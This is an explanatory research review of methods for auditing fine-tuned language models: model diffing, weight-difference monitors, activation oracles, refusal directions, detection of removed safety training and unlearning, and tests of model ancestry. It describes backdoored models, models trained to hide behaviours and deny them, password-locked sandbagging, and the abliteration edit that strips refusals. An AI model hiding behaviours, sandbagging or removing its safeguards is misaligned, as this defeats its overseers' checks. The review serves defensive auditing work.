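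The matrix $P$ keeps the component of a vector along $\bar\delta$ and discards the rest. After the swap, all three models tested predicted the fine-tuning documents worse, and the models based on Qwen and Llama predicted ordinary web text better. For comparison, the same swap along differences between randomly chosen activations from the base model generally had little effect. The Gemma-based model did slightly worse on web text, but swapping along unrelated directions hurt it about as much, presumably because fine-tuning had changed its activations so widely.

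The test shows that the direction helps the model with its narrow data and, in two of three cases, makes it perform worse elsewhere. It also suggests that the lens should fail when the training examples don't share a subject.

### Diluted and broader fine-tuning

The researchers checked this by adding web text to the 40,000 documents behind each false fact. Adding just 4,000 texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of web text and false-fact documents, no agent's average grade was above 2. In the Llama model, 4,000 texts reduced the traces to the baseline level, though the model also learned the false facts less well. But when the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the bad-advice data, some of the trace remained, and agents with the lens still beat the best chat-only agent.

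Minder and colleagues compared three released chat models with their pretrained versions and found no clear signal of ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects. The one exception was seven Chinese phrases at a single token position in one model, and they couldn't determine the phrases' significance without the training data. They also tested three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. These models are closer to what an auditor might meet in practice, and their traces were faint. An agent with only the lens results still did better than one with 50 questions and no lens. But when the lens agent could also ask five questions, it got distracted and lost most of its advantage.

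So the 91% applies to models fine-tuned almost entirely on one subject. Such models exist outside laboratories, since many people fine-tune for one purpose, but the result is weak evidence about commercial assistants.

Comparing the models' outputs can work better when the training was diluted. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores, called logits, that each model gives to every possible next token. The method records the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position in a set of unrelated texts, then counts which tokens it recorded most often. Fine-tuning can consistently raise a token's score and still leave the token far too unlikely for the model ever to write, so this method picks up changes that an auditor would miss in conversation.

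With the same kind of agent and grading that Minder and colleagues used, Diff Mining beat the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio of fine-tuning data to unrelated data, from undiluted to one part in three. On models with many implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of them. A variant groups tokens by the contexts in which they rise together. On a model trained on both cake baking and code comments, it separated the two subjects. It also produced a group almost entirely of fragments in capitals, which matched the headings of the synthetic training documents.

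Kocher and colleagues didn't need the weights for this comparison. A developer could let an auditor run it by exposing both models' full output scores, provided the models share a token vocabulary.

### Reading the weight difference

Averaging activations over unrelated text can reveal only changes that show up on unrelated text. A backdoor ought to stay silent there. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, WeightWatch, avoids the problem by taking its directions from the weight difference, which contains the backdoor whether or not the trigger ever appears. Singular value decomposition splits the difference for one layer into separate pieces:

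$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i$$

The second equation shows that when the incoming activation $a$ points along $v_i$, fine-tuning adds a vector along $u_i$ to the layer's output, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions $u_i$ from each of two matrices per layer, which makes 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. During ordinary conversations, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags any conversation in which a similarity falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include the new value.

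After $n-1$ ordinary conversations, the next ordinary one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance that this rule raises a false alarm on that conversation is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, that bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

The researchers tested the monitor on models with backdoors that switch off refusals, and on models that had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a subject. For the unlearned models, a hit means the monitor flagged a conversation about that subject.

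| Fine-tuning | Target conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, common words as triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor, poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.74% |
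| Unlearning of harmful content | 95% | 0.90% |

The poor result in the second row is probably due to its triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor had already widened its ranges to include them. A rerun with other trigger words gave much better results. On the models with poisoned reinforcement learning, a rival method that uses only outputs detected between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 2%.

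These rates are for conversations. The monitor can catch an attacker who uses a backdoor, but it doesn't help an auditor inspecting a model before release. For such an auditor, Zhong and Raghunathan suggest reading the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction, but they acknowledge that this can't find a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them. Reading these conversations did work for unlearning. Many of the extreme conversations for the Harry Potter model were about Harry Potter, so an auditor could have learned what the developer had tried to remove. Steering sometimes brought the unlearned knowledge back, restoring 77% of one model's original performance on hazardous biology and 39% on hacking.

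They then applied the method to three released chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a million conversations. GPT-5.1 summarised the extreme conversations for each direction. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Qwen had directions for Chinese political essays and far more emoji directions than the other two, and Llama had the most mathematics directions. Some of these differences also appeared in the models' behaviour. On 50 requests where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

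OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could also check the directions against it. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the examples but accounted for three directions, while politics made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples and accounted for none. Mathematics made up 5% to 8% of the data but only 1.5% of the directions, and OLMo was weak at mathematics. The researchers attribute these mismatches to the fact that data can be present without changing a model's behaviour much. A direction is therefore fair evidence that the fine-tuning touched a subject, but the lack of one doesn't reliably show that the data left the subject out.

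WeightWatch found something in ordinary chat tuning where the Activation Difference Lens had found almost nothing. This is probably because the lens reduces the whole change to five averages, whereas WeightWatch keeps over a thousand directions and searches a million conversations for examples of each. But WeightWatch gives the auditor a long list of summaries, many of them vague. For instance, about half of OLMo's directions had the word "multilingual" in their description.

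### Training models to describe the change

Someone still has to interpret the word lists and extreme conversations. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to train a model to report its own fine-tuning in plain language. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses thousands of versions of one base model, each fine-tuned on a known topic. They train a single LoRA adapter to make any of these versions correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" An auditor can then add the adapter to a suspect model and ask it the same question. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and its base model, and has to make a large labelled collection of fine-tuned versions for each base model.

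For the main test, the researchers made 4,760 versions, each trained to bring up a particular topic when a message contained a trigger. One brought up the NBA only when a message began with a code starting 432. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100, and another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.76 on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The same models scored 1.21 when asked without the adapter, and a method that put 20 varied questions to them scored 1.38. The adapter was not given the trigger when it answered, and it did nearly as well (4.58 to 4.66) when the trigger was an invisible character, a type it wasn't trained on. It also worked on LoRA changes of higher rank than those in its training and, to some extent, on full fine-tuning.

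It failed in two ways that matter to an auditor. First, it failed when the task changed. The researchers trained a second adapter to name the headline behind a set of news stories, and it scored 4.22. When they swapped the two adapters, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, little or no better than asking without an adapter. The auditor must therefore know what kind of thing to look for before building the collection.

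The method also failed to identify triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and the adapters got none of 100 right on any of the five models tried. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries. The researchers suggest that a model can produce a hidden behaviour more easily than it can work out which input triggers it, much as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy without containing the password. They call this explanation partly speculative. If it is right, this kind of auditing could reveal what a backdoor does without revealing what triggers it.

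Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a model to answer questions about activations instead. The oracle is a copy of the base model. The auditor inserts an activation $v$ from the model under study by adding it, rescaled to the same length, to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The auditor then types a question after the placeholder. The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples in which it had to describe the instructions behind a conversation, classify a text, or predict the words before or after the activations it received. All the activations in these examples came from the base model, so an auditor can use one oracle on any fine-tuned version without needing a labelled collection of them.

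The oracle could detect some things a model had learned in fine-tuning that the prompt didn't mention. On 20 guessing-game models whose training was 90% ordinary chat, it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals. The researchers also gave it activation differences from six models trained to give bad advice, with ordinary chat making up half their training data. It scored about 2 out of 5, the same as the Activation Difference Lens and slightly better than agents that could only chat with the models. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject of the bad advice. Most of these models behaved well on other subjects, so there may have been little more to find.

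Facts were harder for the oracle to recover. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, showed the models only a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracle would help only with a model that wouldn't answer.

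The oracle is also unreliable because it answers even when it has no evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists invented details and answers too vague to be wrong among its main problems. Another is that an oracle may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor learns nothing they couldn't learn by reading the prompt. New training data and activations from several layers raised the score on the paper's own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still frequently invented details.

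Some apparent failures were due to badly placed cut-offs. Oracles built on Qwen tended to answer "No" to every yes-or-no question. On one task, this gave an accuracy of 50%, even though the relative scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. For open questions, asking repeatedly helped. On the guessing-game task, 47% of answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and accepted an answer only if it came up at least eight times, 94% of the accepted answers were correct, but they discarded about four-fifths of the cases.

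### Harder and more realistic test models

Most of these scores come from models with one implanted peculiarity and no training to conceal it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that are harder to audit, all from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to admit to it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and submitted ten guesses.

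With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised that to 58% without using the target's internals. It had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40% to 47% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. Activation Oracles were among the better internal tools but were still well behind the best prompting tools. Some runs failed because the agent got the right evidence from a tool but didn't use it.

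*AuditBench* tests model diffing only indirectly, because none of its internal tools subtracted the base model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests it more directly, though on narrowly fine-tuned models. The method learns a shared set of features for the base and fine-tuned models and looks for those that fine-tuning changed. It found features shown to affect the implanted behaviour in all ten test models, while three variants of an earlier approach each did so in between four and six. When there was no fine-tuning difference to find, no feature stood out. Auditors need that check as much as the successes, because a method that always produces a plausible subject would also flag models that had no such training.

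Minder and colleagues concluded that narrow test models are too easy to audit, and advised researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the implanted behaviour. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) agreed that many test models are unrealistic, but found that the damage done by training can also make auditing harder. They retrained 80 published models that hid a decision rule, using pairs of better and worse answers instead of fixed answers. The originals had become noticeably worse at conversation, and the retrained models recovered much of that ability. The logit lens, a tool that converts activations directly into likely tokens, tended to improve most at exposing the rule in the models that recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge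 (a correlation of 0.76).

The errors therefore run in both directions. Narrow training can leave a trace that a realistic model wouldn't have, and it can also damage a model so much that a tool which would work on a realistic one fails. Wang and colleagues also advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily, because some of the models trained that way had become worse at conversation. They prefer to average the finished test model with its base:

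$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}} = W_{\text{base}} + q\,\Delta W$$

A smaller $q$ gives a model closer to the original, with a weaker version of the behaviour. Averaging multiplies every singular value of the weight difference by $q$ but leaves the singular directions unchanged, so apart from rounding, a method like WeightWatch would start from the same directions however small $q$ is. Wang and colleagues used averaging in a new set of medical models with implanted biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, and found that it preserved general ability better. Again, an investigating agent's success at finding the biases varied with how well the training had preserved the rest of the model.

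## Can an auditor see safety training, or its removal?

An auditor may also want to know whether anyone trained a model to refuse harmful requests, and whether anyone later undid that training. Most methods for checking this build on a finding about how chat models refuse.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, depended largely on one direction in activation space. To find it, they ran each model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, recorded the activations $h$ at one layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

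$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the form of a request, cancels out. The researchers repeated this for many layers and positions and kept the direction that best controlled refusal. Writing $\hat r$ for $r$ scaled to length one, they could erase the direction from any activation by subtracting the component along it:

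$$h' = h - \hat r(\hat r\cdot h)$$

The models complied with most harmful requests when the direction was erased and refused harmless ones when it was added. Anyone with the weights can make the erasure permanent, an edit hobbyists call abliteration, by replacing each matrix $W$ that writes into these activations with $W' = W - \hat r\hat r^{\top}W$.

According to *Minionese* (2026), later work by Wollschläger and colleagues in 2025 found that families of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate mechanisms. A model may therefore answer a request while still representing it as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including some unrelated to safety, such as refusals of unclear requests. The directions differed, but steering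 along them had much the same effect on how often the model refused.

### Safety behaviour in the weights

A second early result concerned the weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) scored how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks. Removing the weights that mattered only for refusing, about 3% of the total, broke the refusals but left ordinary ability mostly intact.

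*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no such small and separate region in five Llama and Qwen models, so an auditor can't assume that every model has one to check for signs of safety training. The directions in weight space that alignment training changed most strengthened useful and harmful behaviour alike. Both studies can be right, because the first looked for weights that a model needs in order to refuse, while the second tested whether the changes made by safety training occupy a separate part of weight space.

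### Refusal without safety training

A refusal direction is evidence that a model can refuse, but not of how it learned to refuse. Arditi and colleagues found that the direction already exists in base models, before chat training. The base models tested in *Base LLMs refuse too* refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

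One explanation for refusals by base models is that recent pretraining data contains answers copied from ChatGPT and other chatbots, including their refusals. LLaMA 1 7B fits this explanation, because its training data predates ChatGPT and chat fine-tuning did more than reinforce an existing mechanism. But Pythia 12B, whose training data also predates ChatGPT, still refused 13% of harmful requests, according to the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though often ineptly. Copied chatbot text therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a model may learn some refusal from ordinary writing.

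*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the refusal direction in base models differed from the one in their chat versions, and that the base model's direction had limited effect when transferred to the chat model. An auditor with both models could see this change, but couldn't tell from it whether the developer had used demonstrations of refusal, reinforcement learning, or just another chatbot's answers, some of which were refusals.

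### Detecting removed refusals

Textbook abliteration should be easy to recognise for an auditor who has the original model. The formula for the edit gives

$$\Delta W = W' - W = -\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}W)$$

so every edited matrix changes by a matrix of rank one, and the output direction is the same $\hat r$ each time. The edit should even leave a mark in the weights alone. Since $\hat r^{\top}W' = 0$, none of the edited matrices can write anything along $\hat r$, and dozens of matrices are unlikely to share a blocked direction by accident. No published study appears to have scored either check as a detector, and neither would catch someone who removed the refusals by fine-tuning.

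The largest scored study of removed safety training appears to be that of Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, which covers 14 models. The tool needs the weights and some chosen inputs. It runs 16 pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse, and computes the difference of means as above. It then measures how far apart the two groups lie along that direction:

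$$s = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average position and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within the groups. The tool treats a score below 3.5 as suspicious. Messenger also measured how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests.

| Models | Separation score | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
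| Six official chat models | 4.55–8.37 | 5–57% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, also an official chat model | 1.39 | 95% |
| Two base models | 0.48–0.69 | 75–88% |
| Two Dolphin models, fine-tuned without refusals | 1.32–1.38 | 82–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, a Llama 3.1 8B chat model fine-tuned to comply | 5.45 | 97% |

Most of the low scores belong to models that never had safety training, such as the Dolphin models, which started from base models. Only the last three models in the table had working refusals that someone then removed, and the score flags just one of them, by a narrow margin. Mistral's model also scores low, but it is the developer's own release, so treating its score as a sign of tampering would be a false alarm. The low score does match the model's behaviour, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also found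 that it rarely refuses, complying with about 70% of harmful requests.

When Messenger recalculated the cut-offs without the model under test, the tool assigned 10 of the 14 models to the correct one of three categories. Calling every model intact would have been right for seven. The scores are also noisy, and 26 of the 42 confidence intervals (three safety concepts for each model) included the 3.5 cut-off. Scores tend to be too high because the tool uses the same 16 pairs to find the direction and to measure the separation.

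If the auditor has the original model, the tool can also compare the two models' directions. It raises an alarm if the cosine between them falls below 0.8 or the separation changes by more than 20%. The abliterated Llama triggered the alarm on both measures, with a cosine of 0.55 and a 41% change in separation. Messenger counts the abliterated Gemma as caught too, but at the layer where its separation was greatest, the cosine was 0.83 and the change about 15%, both within the limits. The cosine fell below 0.8 only at some other layers. The study didn't compare any harmless fine-tune with its original, so the check's false alarm rate is unknown.

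DarkIdol passed both checks, whichever layer was used. Messenger suspects that fine-tuning mainly changed how DarkIdol turns its internal state into words. That would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding, since the tool measures whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which a model can still do after it stops refusing. An auditor could have identified DarkIdol in minutes by asking it harmful questions. Messenger cites a count of 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face with modified safety training, so a sample of 14 is weak evidence about error rates in practice.

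### Detecting unlearning

Developers also use unlearning to suppress dangerous knowledge, and Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor could often detect the suppressed subject by comparing the model's weights with those of the original model. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, instead trained a simple classifier to tell whether a model produced an output before or after unlearning. The classifier was over 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the unlearned material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

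Chen and colleagues tested two unlearning methods. RMU pushes the model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random vector, while NPO penalises the model for giving its old answers. The classifier learned from a mixture of questions about the suppressed subjects and general exam questions. It could use either the model's text or the activations from just before the model computes its output scores. They found that the activations gave the clearer signal on questions unrelated to the suppressed subjects. In a model with 34 billion weights, NPO visibly shifted the final layer's activations along their main direction. RMU produced such a shift in layer 13 but not in the final layer.

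An auditor needs labelled examples from models with and without unlearning to build such a classifier. Chen and colleagues report high accuracy when they trained it on one model and tested it on another, which makes it more useful to an auditor who lacks the original model. But the classifier had to separate unlearned models from untouched ones, and most models an auditor examines have had some other fine-tuning. These results don't show that the classifier can tell unlearning from, for example, fine-tuning on medical data.

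An auditor who suspects unlearning may also be able to identify what the developer wanted the model to forget. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tested this on 258 models and four unlearning methods, and picked out the forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy. In a student report on the same project, Mou describes two kinds of test. One uses the model's gradients on each example, which requires access to the weights, and the other uses only the model's loss on it.

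### Filtered or suppressed knowledge

A model that can't answer questions about dangerous biology may never have seen the material, or may have learned it and then had the knowledge suppressed. The difference matters because suppressed knowledge can come back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made models of both kinds, with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained the filtered models on text from which they had removed documents containing terms from a list of dangerous biology topics. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining text. They trained the suppressed models on all the text and then applied circuit breaking, which pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original directions.

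The suppressed and filtered models did about equally well on general knowledge and similarly badly on the dangerous topics, but two further tests separated them. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppressed models quickly recovered the dangerous knowledge and the filtered ones did not. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it, while the suppressed ones mostly still failed. Together, the tests might even identify a model with both treatments, which should fail both to recover the knowledge and to use the passage. But both tests observe behaviour rather than internal statistics, and one requires fine-tuning the model.

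Slow relearning is also weaker evidence that data was filtered than these results suggest. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with suppressing a subject during pretraining, which more than doubled the resistance to relearning compared with filtering alone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rewrote the query and key weights of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model without changing its function, and this alone made it relearn more slowly than a filtered model.

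Internal measurements might distinguish the two cases if suppressed knowledge can still be detected in the activations. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), small decoders trained on the hidden layers of unlearned models could still recover supposedly forgotten content. A model can therefore fail every multiple-choice question about a subject while its activations still contain the answers.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs no trained decoder. They subtracted a model's activations for an anonymised question from those for the same question with the real name. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. On a scale from 0 to 2, the scatter in ten chat models averaged 1.2 higher for invented authors than for Harry Potter. They chose the layer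 that separated the two best, which exaggerates the difference, though a fixed layer also worked. After one unlearning method was applied to Llama 3 8B, its answers had no overlap with the correct ones, but its scatter had hardly changed.

An auditor would hope to see this in a suppressed model, but the comparison lacks a model that was never trained on the subject. Peleg and colleagues considered such a model too expensive to train and used invented authors as a substitute. O'Brien and colleagues had already released several such models, alongside suppressed models of the same design, but no published study appears to have measured how well an internal detector can tell the two kinds apart.

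*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) has the closest scored test. Auditors had to identify models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Methods that used only outputs missed some of these models and wrongly flagged many models that hid nothing. Methods that used the models' internals did better, but the researchers still considered these methods vulnerable.

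## Can an auditor tell which model another was built from?

Before training starts, developers fill a network with random numbers, and each new set is unrelated to every other. Two models that start from different sets shouldn't match weight by weight after training, even if they learn from the same data. If two models' weights do match, it is usually because one model descends from the other, or both from a third. This makes shared ancestry easier to establish than most other facts about training. But the auditor needs the weights of both models, so they can't establish descent from a closed model unless its developer cooperates.

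Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, checked this by training four models of 291 million weights each, from two random starting points and on two datasets. Their ancestry test linked only the models with the same starting point. Models that shared only a dataset showed some similar patterns in their attention layers but no significant match between their weights.

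### A permutation test

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis, the claim the test can reject, is that the two models started from independent random weights, though their data and training settings may be identical. The p-value is the chance of seeing a match at least this close if the null hypothesis is true.

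Finding out what chance would produce might seem to require training many more models. The test avoids this with one of the symmetries of neural networks, that reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't change what the network computes. At the start of training every order is equally likely, and the usual optimisers treat all units by the same rule. A reordered copy of the finished model is therefore exactly as likely to have come out of training as the original. If the second model is unrelated, it has no reason to resemble the original more than it resembles the copies. The auditor makes $T$ randomly reordered copies, counts the number $k$ that are at least as similar to the second model as the original is, and computes

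$$p = \frac{k+1}{T+1}$$

Suppose an auditor wants to compare a layer of model A with the corresponding layer in models B and C. Each layer has three hidden units with one weight each: (5, 1, 3) in A, (6, 1, 2) in B, and (2, 6, 1) in C. Three units have only six possible orders, so the auditor can try them all instead of sampling. The table gives the sum of squared differences from B and from C for each order of A's units, with the original order first.

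| Order of A's units | (5, 1, 3) | (5, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 5) | (3, 5, 1) | (1, 3, 5) | (1, 5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to B | 2 | 6 | 18 | 26 | 38 | 42 |
| Distance to C | 38 | 18 | 42 | 2 | 26 | 6 |

No other order brings A as close to B as the original does, so p is 1/6, or 0.17, the lowest value that three units allow. For C, five of the six orders bring A at least as close as the original does, so p is 5/6, or 0.83. Real layers have thousands of units, so p can be far lower. C contains the same numbers as B in a different order, which shows that someone can escape this version of the test by copying a model and then shuffling its units.

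With 99 copies, p can't fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also used a faster version of the test. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both files. For unrelated models the pairing is random, so a standard formula gives the p-value, and the auditor can combine the results from all layers.

The researchers ran the tests on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which make 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The tests gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, which was built from Llama 2 by training it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The faster test still gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for this pair. As a control, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different starting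 points and compared them at four stages with four tests. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, about what chance would produce.

Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse than comparing their weights. CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed from Llama 2's more than those of some unrelated models did. Comparing weights also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. The p-value for that match was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while two other models of the same design gave 0.54 and 0.57.

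Unlike most detector scores, a p-value doesn't require a labelled collection of models to choose a cut-off. An auditor who compares one model with a thousand candidates should expect about ten p-values below 0.01 by chance, but real relatives usually have p-values so low that these false positives hardly matter. However, the auditor can't use the test to distinguish a parent from a sibling, because a low p-value is equally compatible with A descending from B, B from A, or both from a third model.

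### Reordered, pruned and expanded models

Zhu and colleagues designed their second test to work even if someone has shuffled a model's hidden units. Each hidden unit in a modern feed-forward layer multiplies two numbers that come from separate weight matrices, so anyone who reorders the units has to reorder both matrices in the same way. The test runs both models on some text, matches their units once using the first number and once using the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree. The researchers couldn't prove that this gives an exact p-value. But on the 141 unrelated pairs the results were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and on every related pair they were close to zero.

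This version also works on models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means cutting out parts of it, and then training the rest further. The test identified which of the larger model's layers the smaller model's layers came from. In the first layer, the 8,192 remaining hidden units were scattered across the original 14,336. The test still found the relationship after the researchers replaced any one of the 32 feed-forward layers with a wider one trained from scratch.

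Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, usually needs only the embedding tables, which hold a row of $n$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It finds the rotation that best carries one model's table onto the other's. For related models, this rotation is close to leaving everything in place, or to a simple reordering, and the sum of its diagonal entries is large once any reordering is undone. For unrelated models it should be a random rotation. If $c$ is the largest sum that any reordering gives, the estimated p-value is

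$$p \approx n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

where the factor $n!$ allows for having tried every reordering.

Zhang and Goldstein tested this on a small Qwen model with $n = 896$. They replaced its vocabulary and embedding table, set the new table to zeros, and trained the model on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, $c$ was 94.5 and the match was not significant. By the end, $c$ was 325.9 because the rest of the network had made the new table align with the old one. Since $c^2/2$ is then about 53,100 and $\ln(896!)$ is about 5,200, p is roughly $e^{-47{,}900}$, or 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰.

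Such exponents can't be taken literally, because they rest on the assumption that the tables of unrelated models differ by a perfectly random rotation, which the researchers proved only for a table of fresh random numbers. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact exponent, and the method recovered every known relationship among 25 further models. It also showed that the developers of SOLAR 10.7B had built it by stacking the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B on the last 24.

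### Fingerprints

Other methods reduce each model to a fingerprint, a short summary that later training should leave mostly intact, and score how similar two fingerprints are. Most of these methods need pairs of models already labelled as related or unrelated to set the score above which two models count as related.

HuRef multiplies weight matrices together to get products that stay the same when someone reorders or rescales the model's parts. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, HuRef takes these products from the attention and feed-forward layers and turns them into an image that people can compare by eye. It can't compare models of different widths.

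*REEF* (2024) compares activations. The auditor runs both models on the same 200 questions and, for each model, makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of questions. Writing $K$ and $L$ for the two tables after centring, the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

where the top multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The score is 1 when the tables are proportional. Since each table has one row per question, the models can have different widths.

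*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest fingerprint. For each layer, they compute the standard deviation of the weights in the attention mechanism's query, key, value and output matrices. This gives four curves across the layers, and the score is the average correlation between two models' curves. The curves barely changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, and they remained similar when Alibaba expanded a 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model into a larger one.

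Zhang and Goldstein compared these methods with their own on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for tracing models.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| Layer-by-layer spread | Standard deviations of attention weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Embedding tables | 1.000 | 100% |

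The three methods that use only weights did very well on LeaFBench, but the benchmark contains no pruned or expanded models, so the scores don't cover those harder cases.

REEF also made mistakes when *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced it on 34 public models. REEF's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.97, but it ranked the true source first in only 15 of 22 cases. Zhang and Goldstein found scores above 0.9 for some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have no known connection. Models trained on similar text may well group questions in similar ways, whatever weights they started from.

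Newer fingerprints have so far been tested only on fairly easy cases. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the singular values of feed-forward matrices. Its method separated 29 pairs of models perfectly, but so did a version of HuRef. That is too few pairs to give a good estimate of the false-positive rate in a public collection of many thousands of models, and the paper lists accidental matches in large collections as an open question. *AttnDiff* (2026) measures how a model's attention shifts when a prompt contradicts itself, and models from the same family formed visible clusters.

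### The Pangu dispute

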